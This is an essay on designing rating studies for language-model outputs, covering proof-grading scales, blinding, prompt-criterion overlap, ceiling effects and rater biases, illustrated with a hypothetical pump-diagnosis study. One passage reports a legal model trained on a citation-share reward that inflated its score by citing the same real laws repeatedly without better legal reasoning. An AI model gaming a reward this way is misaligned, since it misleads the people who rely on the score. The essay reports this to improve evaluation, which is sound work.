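The corpus also allowed a direct comparison of scoring with pairwise choice. For each of a set of hard problems, o4-mini wrote eight proofs and then picked the best. On average, 26% of its proofs were correct. Its picks were correct 36% of the time when it graded each proof separately and 47% of the time when it compared proofs two at a time. Human judges decided which proofs were correct, so these gains reflect better proofs. The results don't show whether human raters would gain as much from comparing pairs.

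*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes IMO-ProofBench, which scores proofs from 0 to 7 instead of marking them right or wrong. It has 60 problems, each with its own marking guide. A complete proof gets 7 points, one with minor errors gets 6, a mostly wrong one with some relevant results gets 1, and the rest get 0. Human experts may also give any whole number in between. Luong and colleagues argue that graders will always differ somewhat on whether a claim has enough justification, and that these differences matter less on a longer scale than when proofs are marked only right or wrong.

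The large drop from 6 points to 1 keeps fluent but unfinished work from earning half marks. One problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried functions of the form ax + b, found g(x) = 5x, and declared it the only solution. The answer is correct, but the proof doesn't rule out functions that aren't straight lines, and Luong and colleagues say it would earn few points or none. An engineer who scored it the way they would score a pump report might well give it 4 out of 5.

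The benchmark also includes a case where a checklist failed. One model solved a problem by a method that the marking guide did not cover. Its main lemma lacked a condition that was easy to supply, and a human expert gave the solution 6 points. An automatic grader using the guide marked the whole solution wrong.

Some graders have since become even stricter. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), a proof gets 7 points only if it is complete, and 0 if any step it depends on is unproven. Official graders at the 2026 IMO gave the system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. The system's own automatic graders had given it about 32.

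Few professional analyses could meet such standards, and perhaps few should have to, since a diagnosis with one gap may still prevent a pump from failing. But written justifications and an "uncertain" label would add little work to an ordinary rating study and would let readers see why an output got its score.

### Choosing between legal analyses

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how to run a blinded pairwise comparison. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to reason about Chinese court cases. Three people with formal legal training then compared 500 pairs of reasoning texts. Half of the pairs matched the trained model's text with one from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and the other half matched it with one from the original Qwen3-8B. The annotators did not know which model had written which text, and the researchers randomised the order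 within each pair. The 500 cases covered criminal, civil and administrative law and ranged from simple to complex.

For each pair, each of the three annotators chose a winner or a tie, separately for helpfulness and factual correctness. A text won only if at least two annotators preferred it, and otherwise the pair counted as a tie. This rule usefully prevents one annotator's preference from deciding the winner.

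The study's win rates for reasoning, however, come from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which compared the texts using the correct judgment and a reference analysis. In these comparisons, the trained model beat DeepSeek-R1 on helpfulness in 70.19% of cases, up from 18.37% for the original model. On factual correctness, the win rate rose from 16.46% to 64.47%. The researchers checked Gemini's verdicts against the human panel's choices, and the two agreed 84% of the time. That agreement is good evidence for differences as large as these, but it would be weak evidence for a difference of a few points.

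These percentages are win rates, so they do not mean that the reasoning was 70% better. Helpfulness was also a broad criterion, covering whether the text was clear, logical and useful for solving the problem, so readers cannot tell from a win which of the three had improved.

### When the prompt asks for what the raters reward

A careful panel can still report an inflated gain if the new prompt orders the model to show the very feature that a criterion rewards. This is prompt-criterion overlap. Suppose that the standard prompt asks for a diagnosis of the pump with reasons, and the chain-of-thought prompt asks for the same thing under the headings "Observations", "Possible causes", "Diagnosis" and "Action". The engineers score logical structure out of 5, with 3 points for a sound argument and 2 for clear headings. Both replies argue equally well and get the 3 points, but only the new prompt's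 reply has headings:

(5 − 3) / 3 = 0.67, or a gain of 67%.

An assistant who knew nothing about pumps could have produced the same gain by typing four headings into the baseline reply. To test whether the headings caused the gain, researchers can add them to the baseline outputs, change nothing else, and have new raters score them. If the gain disappears, it came from the headings.

It is harder to judge a case where the prompt tells the model to consider other causes and the completeness criterion awards a point for each cause mentioned. The model may rule out a worn bearing for a good reason, which is a real improvement, or it may just list five faults. Both would earn points, but raters can tell them apart if the criterion requires them to check whether the reason for rejecting each cause is correct.

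Hu and colleagues measured a similar effect in training, where a model receives rewards for its outputs instead of instructions. One reward was the share of a text's legal citations that referred to real laws. Using this reward throughout training raised the share from 0.542 to 0.934, but the model's score for applying the law hardly moved, from 0.667 to 0.669. The share rose because the model cited the same real laws repeatedly, which increased the number of citations from 3.18 to 12.46 per response. For example, a text with two real citations and one invented one scores 2/3, or 0.67. If it keeps the invented citation but cites each real law five times, it scores 10/11, or 0.91.

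Overlap between the prompt and the scoring rules biases a comparison when only the new prompt contains those rules, but not when both conditions get the same instructions. Dekoninck and colleagues told every model to explain each step, and told the judges to hold models to that. This may have raised all the scores, but it gave no model a special advantage.

Outputs can also come to fit a particular grader even when no single instruction causes it. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) treats a gap between automatic and human scores for mathematical proofs as a possible sign of this. Rating studies could make a similar comparison by having a second panel score the outputs with criteria it wrote without seeing either prompt. If that panel finds a much smaller gain, the first panel's criteria probably matched the prompt too closely.

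A consistent format can be useful, since an engineer who can go straight to "Action" may fix the pump sooner, but it should not be counted as better reasoning. Researchers can leave headings out of the score for logical structure and report them separately, for example by stating that 95% of outputs had all four headings under the new prompt and 10% under the old one. To show that the format helps, they could time how long engineers take to find the recommended action. They should also ask for the same headings in the standard prompt, to check whether the format requires chain of thought.

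Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for high-myopia multiple-choice question generation*, reported format compliance separately from expert ratings. They had five chatbots write exam questions about severe short-sightedness, using a prompt that specified the layout in detail. All five models scored 100% on compliance with that layout, but this score does not measure whether the medical content is correct.

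### When nearly everything scores 5

The expert ratings in the same study had a different problem, a ceiling effect, in which outputs cluster at the top of the scale and raters cannot show that one is better than another. Two ophthalmologists rated 300 questions, 60 from each model, on six scales from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. For content rigor, which covered agreement with accepted medical knowledge, the median and lower quartile were both 5 for every model, so at least three-quarters of each model's questions received the top score.

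Yet the models were not equally accurate. The answer marked as correct was right in all 60 questions from two of the models and in 57 from two others. A difference of three questions could be chance, but the medians would not have shown it either way. Even if the ophthalmologists had given those three questions a 1 and all the others a 5, the median would still have been 5, while the mean would have fallen to 4.8. The raters were not simply generous, since their median score for the quality of the wrong options was 5 for three models but 4.5 for another and 4 for the last.

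In *Before the Action*, between 95% and 98% of the scores in scientific subjects were 4.0 or higher. The judges found it easier to prefer one hypothesis to another than to give either a low score. Scores on strict scales also approach the maximum as models improve. On the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, the best expert-graded result in the original paper was 65.7%. By March 2026, Google DeepMind's Aletheia had reached 91.9% on the leaderboard cited in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026).

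A ceiling usually makes a gain look smaller. From a baseline of 4.8 out of 5, even a perfect prompt could add only 0.2 points, or about 4%. But when researchers average several criteria and one is already at its ceiling, the gain can come only from the others. In the earlier comparison of the long and short pump replies, both scored 5 for technical accuracy, so the entire 62.5% gain came from structure and completeness. If accuracy has no room to rise and structure does, a reported improvement in the analyses may largely reflect how the text is arranged.

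Researchers can check for a ceiling before the main study by having raters score a few baseline outputs from the practice tasks. If most of them get 5, the best remedy is to use harder tasks, because the model is more likely to get them wrong. A stricter definition of 5 can also help. For the pump, a rater might give a 5 only to a report that correctly rules out two other causes. If neither change is practical, experts can choose between two outputs, which still shows which one they prefer, though not by how much.

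## Blinding the raters to the prompt

Even with clear criteria, raters have to use some judgement, which can be affected by knowing which prompt produced an output. Suppose a report on the rattling pump states that the low inlet pressure "points to the strainer" without further explanation. An engineer who knows that the model had to reason step by step may assume that it ruled out the other causes, and give the report 4 for logical structure. If the engineer thinks the report came from the standard prompt, the same sentence may look like a guess and earn a 3. Because either score is defensible, the engineer may never notice that knowing the prompt affected the rating.

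A few such decisions are enough to create a gain. Suppose two sets of 20 reports each deserve an average rating of 3.0. If the engineer gives one extra point to each of four chain-of-thought reports, that set's average rises to 3.2, and the researchers will report a gain of about 7%.

Blinding prevents this by hiding from raters which prompt, model or author produced an output. In principle, it matters most when the raters wrote the prompts or the paper, because they want the new prompt to score higher. But they have probably read so many of its outputs while tuning it that they could recognise one without a label.

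### What medical trials have measured

The best measurements of this bias come from medical trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same patients, and only one set knew who had received the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) combined 16 such trials with 2,854 patients. The assessors used rating scales to grade outcomes such as facial wrinkles or the severity of Parkinson's disease. Because the scales differed, the researchers expressed each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their mean.

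By the blinded assessors' scores, the new treatments had an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations. The unblinded assessors' scores put the effect 0.23 higher, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.06 to 0.40. The paper also describes this result as an exaggeration of 68%, which is the same shift divided by the blinded effect:

0.23 / 0.34 = 0.68, or 68%.

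The percentage exaggeration depends on how large the effect was to begin with. A shift of 0.23 standard deviations would exaggerate a large effect of 0.8 by 29% and a small effect of 0.2 by 115%. The shift in standard deviations is therefore more useful than the percentage for applying to another study.

Suppose engineers' scores for the pump reports have a baseline mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A shift of 0.23 standard deviations would then be about 0.18 points, so a gain that blinded engineers put at 0.27 points (9%) would become 0.45 points (15%) without blinding. A 40% gain would be 1.2 points, far more than a bias of average size could produce alone.

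Some trials had a much larger bias than the average. In one comparison of two wrinkle fillers, the effect was 0.47 standard deviations when rated by blinded assessors and 1.57 when rated by the unblinded treating investigator. But the blinded assessors judged photographs, while the investigator examined the patients in person, which may explain some of the difference.

This problem affects the average too. In the six trials where both sets of assessors used the same type of procedure, the shift was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.24. In the other ten it was 0.30. These groups are too small to show whether procedure explains the gap, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues concluded that differences in procedure had not clearly influenced their result. However, blinded and unblinded raters of a written analysis would read the same text, so 0.09 may be the closer comparison.

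The same team had already studied yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012), which combined 21 trials with 4,391 patients. They measured effects as odds ratios, the odds of failure under the new treatment divided by the odds under the old one, so a lower number favours the new treatment. On average, the unblinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one (interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found that a treatment halved the odds of failure (an odds ratio of 0.50), unblinded assessors would typically find an odds ratio of 0.50 × 0.64 = 0.32.

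Reclassifying only 3% of the patients in the median trial would have removed this bias. The unblinded assessors were also generous to both groups, recording 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors among patients on the old treatment and 35% fewer among patients on the new one. A study of prompts could show the same pattern, so good baseline scores do not prove that the raters were impartial.

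Close agreement between raters does not rule out bias either. The wrinkle trial had the largest bias of the 16 trials, even though an earlier study had found that assessors agreed very well on the scale it used. Raters can agree closely because they share a preference.

Later reviews support blinding, but with smaller or less certain estimates. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports the ratio of 0.64 and the shift of 0.23 for subjective outcomes. Each figure comes from only one of the two studies above, and Hróbjartsson also co-authored the 2016 review, so it does not confirm them independently. Across four studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes, the combined ratio was 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13), which indicates little or no average bias. Knowing the treatment can hardly change a laboratory reading, but it could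 more easily affect a score for logical structure, which depends much more on opinion.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies. For yes-or-no outcomes, they give three estimates of what happens when assessors are unblinded:

| Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Certainty, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of assessors within the same trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | Moderate |
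| Blinded trials against other, unblinded trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | Low |
| The same, adjusted for other differences between trials | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | Very low |

The comparison within trials deserves the most weight because it compares the same patients and treatments. It still shows an exaggeration, though less than half as large as the 36% implied by the ratio of 0.64. The adjusted figure is slightly in the opposite direction, but it comes from a single study.

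How much the bias varies may matter more than its average. Savović, Turner and colleagues (2017) analysed 2,443 trials in the ROBES study, *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*. Where blinding was absent, inadequate or unclear, the odds ratios were 0.87 times those in well-blinded trials (0.80 to 0.93). This figure covers the blinding of patients and staff as well as assessors. The average bias was the same for subjective outcomes as for deaths, which assessors cannot misjudge, so some of it probably came from something other than assessment. But results for subjective outcomes varied more when blinding was lacking, and the researchers concluded that the direction and size of the bias were unpredictable.

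One possible reason is that conscientious assessors who know who received the treatment try too hard to be fair and mark it down. In the 2012 review, the ratio in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average as a correction factor. Readers of an unblinded prompting study cannot subtract 0.23 standard deviations and treat the rest as the true gain.

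These reviews do not directly support the idea that authors make the most biased raters. In both, Hróbjartsson and colleagues scored how involved the unblinded assessors were in each trial and found no significant link between involvement and bias, but with only 21 and 16 trials, they could easily have missed one. They still expect assessors with a strong preference to be more biased. They are probably right, but they infer this from the assessors' motives rather than from a measured difference.

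### Experiments that change only the label

Researchers can isolate the effect of knowing the source by showing people identical texts under different labels. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 adults in the United States to rate the logic of 32 short comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each group saw the comments labeled as coming from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or saw no label. Humans with AI assistance had written all of the comments.

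The fallacious comments averaged 3.35 under the human label and 2.53 under the AI label, so changing only the label from AI to human raised their average by 32%. Participants who saw no label gave them 2.40, so the human label raised scores far more than the AI label did. Sound comments scored about the same under every label.

Participants may have checked less when they trusted the source. Those who saw a label crediting a human, with or without AI assistance, finished in about 25 minutes on average instead of 28, and were about as confident as everyone else. A favourable label could do the most harm when raters are supposed to catch errors. In the faulty pump analysis described earlier, for example, an engineer who trusted the prompt might read past the invented claim that the crew had cleaned the strainer.

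The participants were not experts, but training in the task does not seem to remove the effect. Cao and Zhou (2026), in *Human or machine?*, gave 60 master's students of translation two Chinese versions of the same English text, one by a professional translator and one by GPT-4. Half of the students saw the true labels and the other half saw them swapped, so any real difference in quality cancelled out. The students scored each translation out of 15 for fidelity, fluency and completeness combined. Translations averaged 12.35 under the AI label and 13.67 under the human label.

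These students had edited each translation and recorded every change before scoring it, so they had read closely. Even so, 73.3% of the scores under the human label were 13 or higher, compared with 41.7% under the AI label. The students also made more changes to the translations labeled as AI, an average of 7.48 compared with 6.35 for those labeled as human.

Both experiments compared human work with AI work, and work labelled as AI scored lower. In a comparison of prompts, a model writes both outputs, so a general distrust of AI would affect them equally. The relevant labels are closer to "new prompt" and "old prompt", which neither experiment tested. Raters would probably favour the new prompt, but these experiments didn't measure by how much.

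Researchers could find out by swapping the labels, as Cao and Zhou did. Suppose that a panel of engineers gave these average scores:

| Report written under | Labelled "standard" | Labelled "chain-of-thought" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 3.3 | 3.5 |

The chain-of-thought reports score 0.3 points higher under either label, and the chain-of-thought label adds 0.2 points to either kind of report. A study that showed only the true labels would compare 3.0 with 3.5 and report a gain of 17%, although the reports themselves account for a gain of only 10%. The researchers would have to tell the engineers about the false labels afterwards, as both teams did with their participants.

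### When raters can tell anyway

Removing the labels does not help much if raters can work out the condition from the text. This de facto unblinding can happen even in careful studies.

*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that explains glucose readings to patients. Six senior diabetes clinicians wrote answers to patients' questions about 12 cases. The same six then rated the chatbot's answers and one another's, but not their own. The answers carried no names or sources. Each of the 288 answers went to three clinicians, who scored it on six qualities and guessed whether a human clinician or a language model had written it, or chose "not sure".

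The chatbot's answers averaged 4.37 out of 5, and the clinicians' answers 3.58. This difference could reflect better answers even if the raters recognised the chatbot. It was largest for empathy, and a rater might recognise the chatbot by its unusual patience and also fairly give it a high score for that. But if the raters often recognised the source, their opinions of chatbots or of their fellow clinicians could also have affected the scores. Guo and colleagues accurately call the study "source-masked" because the researchers hid the source, though the raters may still have recognised it.

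The chatbot's answers were also longer than the clinicians'. The researchers had suggested 150 to 250 words to the clinicians but gave the chatbot no length guideline. Length can affect scores directly, but here it could also have helped raters guess which answers came from the chatbot.

Chain-of-thought outputs are recognizable in a similar way. They tend to start with observations and end with the diagnosis. They often have numbered steps, and they include causes that are then rejected. An engineer who has read ten pump reports of each kind can probably sort the next ten. Even the blinded pathologists in the study of mouth lesions could have learned to tell the two kinds of list apart, because the chain-of-thought lists were about twice as long.

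When raters judge the reasoning, researchers cannot hide that one output contains more of it. They can make the conditions more alike by asking for reasons in both, and they can withhold the purpose of the comparison. To favour the new prompt, raters have to recognise its outputs and know, or guess, that the researchers hope those outputs will score higher. An engineer who has only agreed to score 40 pump diagnoses may notice that some are more methodical without connecting this to a hypothesis. It is much harder to keep the hypothesis from raters who helped write the paper.

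### A procedure for blinding

None of the following steps is expensive compared with the experts' time. For a study of pump diagnoses, they might go like this:

1. Recruit raters who have not written the prompts, read outputs during tuning or joined the paper as authors. Outside raters are also easier to keep blinded. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined medical trials in which at least some participants or staff knew the treatment. Independent assessors were blinded in 15 of the 21 trials that used them, while doctors or carers were blinded in 6 of 25.
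2. Have someone who will not rate replace the file names with random codes and keep the key. A file called "cot_07" tells a rater everything. Nobody should open the key until the raters have submitted their scores and the researchers have settled how to analyse them.
3. Convert all the outputs to a common layout, with the same font and plain paragraphs. Remove headings, numbering and phrases that echo the prompt, such as "thinking step by step", by the same rules in both conditions. A person who does not know the conditions should check that the meaning has survived. If the study also scores presentation, a separate panel can rate the originals.
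4. Shuffle the outputs separately for each rater, as the researchers did in the fertility study. If raters are scoring outputs one at a time, they should not see both versions of a task side by side, because the contrast makes the conditions obvious. One solution is to give each engineer only one version of each task, with half of the tasks from each prompt.
5. Tell the raters what to score and how, but not which prompts the study compares or which result the researchers expect. The practice examples should not reveal this either. Explain the study once the scores are in.
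6. After a rater has finished scoring, describe the two conditions, show a random sample of the outputs again and ask which condition produced each one. Allow "cannot tell", and ask for the reason behind each guess. Guo and colleagues collected the guesses along with the scores, which saves time, but raters who know that this question is coming may look for clues while they score.

When almost everyone with the right expertise is already on the research team, blinded outsiders may be able to score only some of the outputs, say 60. It is better to base the main result on those 60 than to have the team score everything and use the outsiders' scores as a check. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against such checks in their 2012 review because they include too few cases to detect bias in the team's scores.

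The paper should then explain how the researchers hid the condition, since "blinded" can mean many things. The review *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* includes 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported that the assessors were blind to the treatment, but five did not say how the researchers kept them blind. Kahan and colleagues examined 125 trials with assessed outcomes, and in half of them readers could not tell whether the assessment was blinded.

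### What the guesses can show

Kahan and colleagues note that medical researchers rarely test or report whether blinding held. The simplest test is to have raters guess which prompt produced each output and compare their guesses with chance. Suppose an engineer scores 40 pump reports, 20 from each prompt, and then guesses the prompt correctly for 32 of them. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 32 right less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the engineer could evidently tell the reports apart.

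Guo and colleagues made this comparison with 50% and also looked at each rater separately. The second step matters because an average of 60% could come from five raters who were guessing and one who recognised almost everything. A few other details affect the result:

- Researchers should report "cannot tell" separately. Counting it as a wrong guess lowers the accuracy and makes the blinding look better than it was.
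- Accuracy far below 50% is also a warning. An engineer who gets only 8 of 40 right can tell the two kinds of report apart, but has mistaken which is which.
- One rater's guesses are not independent of each other. An engineer who decides that every report with a rejected cause comes from the new prompt will tend to be right, or wrong, about all of them together. A test that treats them as 40 separate coin tosses therefore overstates its certainty.
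- A result near 50% from a small sample proves little. If the engineer gets 20 of 40 right, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

If the guesses are better than chance, the next step is to see how the scores vary with them. For the engineer who got 32 right, the averages might be:

| Actual prompt | Engineer guessed standard | Engineer guessed chain-of-thought | All reports |
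|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.0 (16 reports) | 3.5 (4 reports) | 3.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 3.1 (4 reports) | 3.6 (16 reports) | 3.5 |

Overall, reports produced with chain-of-thought prompting score 0.4 points, or 13%, higher. Among reports that the engineer guessed came from the same prompt, the gain is only 0.1 points. The scores seem to depend much more on which prompt the engineer thought was used than on which one actually was.

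The real gain may be larger than 0.1. The engineer may have guessed from the quality of the reports, naming the new prompt whenever one was well argued. In that case, the guess followed from the high score. The four standard reports in the second column may have been unusually thorough, which would explain both the wrong guesses and the score of 3.5. Comparing them with typical chain-of-thought reports would then hide a real improvement.

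The engineer's reasons can help here. "It rules out the bearing properly" suggests a guess based on quality, while "the other ones are never laid out like this" suggests that the engineer recognized the format. But people do not always know what gave them an impression, and no calculation can recover the scores the engineer would have given without that impression. *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, a review, states that no analysis can reliably correct this kind of bias once it has entered a study.

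The guesses can therefore reveal a problem, but solving it takes new ratings. Researchers can remove the clues that the engineer mentioned and give the reports to a new panel. If the new panel's guesses are close to chance and the gain is still about 0.4, knowledge of the prompt was probably not the cause. If the gain shrinks, the researchers should check that the editing did not also remove some of the reasoning. When the clues are an inseparable part of the reasoning, swapping the labels is the better test, because it measures the effect of the raters' beliefs without removing anything from the text.

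## Biases that remain when raters are blinded

Blinding hides which prompt produced a pump report, but the engineer rating it still reacts to how it is written. A long, confident report can look careful before the engineer has checked any of its statements. Such biases distort a comparison mainly when they favour one prompt, because a bias that raises every score equally does little harm.

### Length

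Longer analyses score higher partly because they often contain more useful content. For example, ruling out a worn bearing as the cause of a fault takes a sentence or two. But readers also take length as a sign of effort, especially when the content is slow to check. Chain-of-thought outputs are usually longer, so both effects increase their gain in ratings.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had judges choose the better of two answers, or declare a tie, on 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of each answer, in about 100 or 50 words, some correct and others with spelling, grammar or factual errors. The judges were 377 crowdworkers, two language models and 20 people with master's degrees, whom the paper calls experts. All of them tended to favour longer answers, though the experts did so least.

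Even so, length mattered a good deal to the experts. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. From the experts' choices, long correct answers got 1162 points, long answers with one minor factual error 1137, and short correct answers 1029. The Elo formula turns the difference between the last two into an expected share of wins:

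1 / (1 + 10^((1029 − 1137) / 400)) = 0.65.

The ratings imply that the experts would prefer the long answer with a mistake to the short correct one about 65% of the time. They rated long answers with several major errors much lower, at only 892 points. These ratings are rough because they come from only 200 comparisons, and the judges had master's degrees but were not necessarily specialists in the subjects of the questions.

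In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. The levels differed only in the prompt, which asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including completeness and clear reasoning. Fifty-one practising lawyers compared the answers in pairs and preferred the higher-level one 66.9% of the time.

The higher-level outputs were also longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the lower-level outputs to be longer than the higher-level ones and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. Applied to the overall result, that would be 11 of the 16.9 points above 50%. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better output as much as being shorter hurts it. They don't call all of this bias, because good legal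 work deals with exceptions, which makes it longer.

In the diabetes study, Guo and colleagues found no significant link between word count and overall quality scores, although the chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73. Longer answers by clinicians scored lower on empathy, by about 0.24 points per 100 words. These findings are evidence against a length bias, but few of the human answers were as long as the chatbot's. One clinician averaged 191 words, and the other five about 49. Even if length had no effect, recognizing the source could have affected the scores, since raters identified it correctly in 81% of their ratings.

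Adjusting for length can also remove a real benefit. Suppose standard reports on the pump average 100 words and a score of 3.0, while chain-of-thought reports average 150 words and 3.6. Among reports from the same prompt, each additional 10 words is associated with a score 0.1 points higher. The adjustment would then attribute 0.5 points of the 0.6-point gain to length and only 0.1 to the prompt. This is fair if the extra words are padding, but wrong if they explain why the bearing is not to blame, since the engineers were right to reward that explanation. Word counts can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers should report the gain with and without the adjustment.

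Researchers could separate the two by padding the standard reports with 50 words that are true but useless, such as a reminder that the impeller spins, and giving them to new raters. If the average rises from 3.0 to 3.1, length alone adds about 0.1 points, and most of the 0.6-point gain needs another explanation.

Researchers can check for a preference for length with less work by using scores they already have. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial with simulated data, compares scores from language models with scores from humans. The gap grew by 0.23 points for every 9.5 extra words, which none of the tutorial's earlier checks, including those for agreement, had detected. Researchers could compare a human panel's scores with a checklist that another expert has marked item by item. The method cannot detect a preference for length that both sets of raters share.

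### Assertive tone

People tend to believe a statement more readily when the writer sounds sure of it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told five language models to write either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, on tasks such as summarising news articles and giving how-to instructions. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

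The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive outputs. They reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers' check was not independent, because they had also designed the instructions. The crowdworkers were not specialists, and an engineer who knows pumps may be less easily swayed, at least on familiar faults.

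This bias could work against chain-of-thought prompting or in its favor. "The pump is cavitating; check the strainer" sounds certain, while a report that considers a bearing fault before naming the "most likely" cause sounds less certain. But a chain in which every step begins with "therefore" can sound more certain than the readings justify. Researchers have to measure the tone of their own outputs, as Hosking and colleagues did by asking a separate group to rate assertiveness from 1 to 5.

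They can then edit a few reports so that "is probably blocked" becomes "is blocked", and show the two versions to different raters. The accuracy score should not go up. If the readings leave real doubt, it should go down, because the readings don't justify the confident wording.

### Apparent thoroughness

A report can also look thorough because it is dense, covers many topics or cites many sources. Checking each source takes time, so a busy rater may count them instead. In *Plausibility as Failure* (December 2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues describe three academic researchers who assessed chatbot answers in three rounds without knowing which chatbot had written which answer. The researchers tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

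One prompt was about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes from other documents. None of the three evaluators objected. On a question about delayed buses, Gemini used 1,551 words and Mistral's LeChat used 386. The researchers judged that the extra words did not improve quality proportionately.

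The study is small, and its conclusions rest largely on the researchers' reading of scores and comments. They did not show raters the same answer with and without its references, so they could not measure how many points the references added. The same bias could also affect chain-of-thought studies, because a list of rejected causes can make a report look diligent too. Researchers can test for this by taking reports that properly rule out one cause and adding three more rejected causes without giving reasons. A rise in the completeness score would indicate that raters are rewarding the list itself.

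### Order of presentation

When raters compare two outputs, the first may set the standard for the second, or the second may be fresher in their minds. Wu and Aji's experts favoured the second answer, while both language models leaned towards the first. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) found much less order bias in *PARIKSHA*, a study of ten Indian languages. When they repeated 10% of their comparisons with the answers swapped, the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. Their raters were native speakers rather than subject experts, and each verdict combined three votes, which may have hidden individual raters' biases.

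Presentation order raises the win rate of chain-of-thought prompting only if its outputs appear more often in the position raters favour. Suppose two prompts are equally good, but raters pick the second output in 60% of pairs. If the chain-of-thought output always comes second, it wins 60% of the time. If it comes second in half of the pairs, it wins 60% of those and 40% of the others, for an average of 50%.

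Counterbalancing means showing each prompt's output first equally often. It cancels order bias in the average but doesn't make any single choice more reliable. It also lets researchers easily detect the bias by comparing a prompt's win rate when its output comes first with its win rate when it comes second.

The order in which raters read the reports also affects single scores. Oliveira and colleagues observed their evaluators relying more on surface features as the tasks became denser. If engineers scored all the standard reports in the morning and the chain-of-thought reports when they were tired, the chain-of-thought reports could score higher because the engineers read them less carefully. Shuffling the reports prevents this from favouring either prompt.

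### The halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a general impression or one striking quality shifts a rater's scores on all criteria in the same direction. Raters can see numbered steps at a glance, so a tidy chain of thought may make a good first impression and lead them to score its accuracy too high.

Hosking and colleagues found a halo effect by showing crowdworkers answers to a different question. The mismatch made the answers irrelevant but didn't affect their accuracy, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the question. The crowdworkers rightly rated these answers less relevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions.

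Wu and Aji's experts showed something similar when they judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Several major factual errors lowered the rating for language from 1109 to 1010, almost as far as grammar mistakes did (992). Cutting a correct answer to half its length lowered its accuracy rating by 140 points, while one minor factual error lowered it by 90. Since GPT-4 wrote each version separately, some of these differences could come from wording.

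Researchers can detect a halo effect by planting an error in a report, but not from correlated scores alone. Suppose two panels of engineers score ordinary pump reports, and in both panels the scores for technical accuracy and logical structure correlate at 0.7. The researchers then plant one error in a copy of each report, calling the impeller "the stationary part of the pump", although it spins. Nothing else in the argument depends on this, so only the accuracy score should fall. Each engineer sees only one version of each report.

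| Criterion | Original, both panels | Planted error, panel A | Planted error, panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical accuracy | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Logical structure | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Completeness | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Both panels noticed the error. Panel A didn't let it affect the score for structure, so the correlation of 0.7 between its accuracy and structure scores probably reflects real differences between reports. Panel B took half a point off structure for every point it took off accuracy, although the argument had not changed. If a new prompt raised panel B's accuracy scores by 0.4 points, the halo effect alone might therefore raise its structure scores by about 0.2, assuming the effect is as strong when accuracy rises as when it falls.

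The error should be one that raters will notice but that leaves the diagnosis consistent with the reasoning. If the copy said that the inlet pressure was high, the diagnosis would no longer follow, and the structure score ought to fall even without a halo effect. If the accuracy score doesn't fall at all, the raters have missed the error, so the test cannot measure the halo effect.

### Differences in severity

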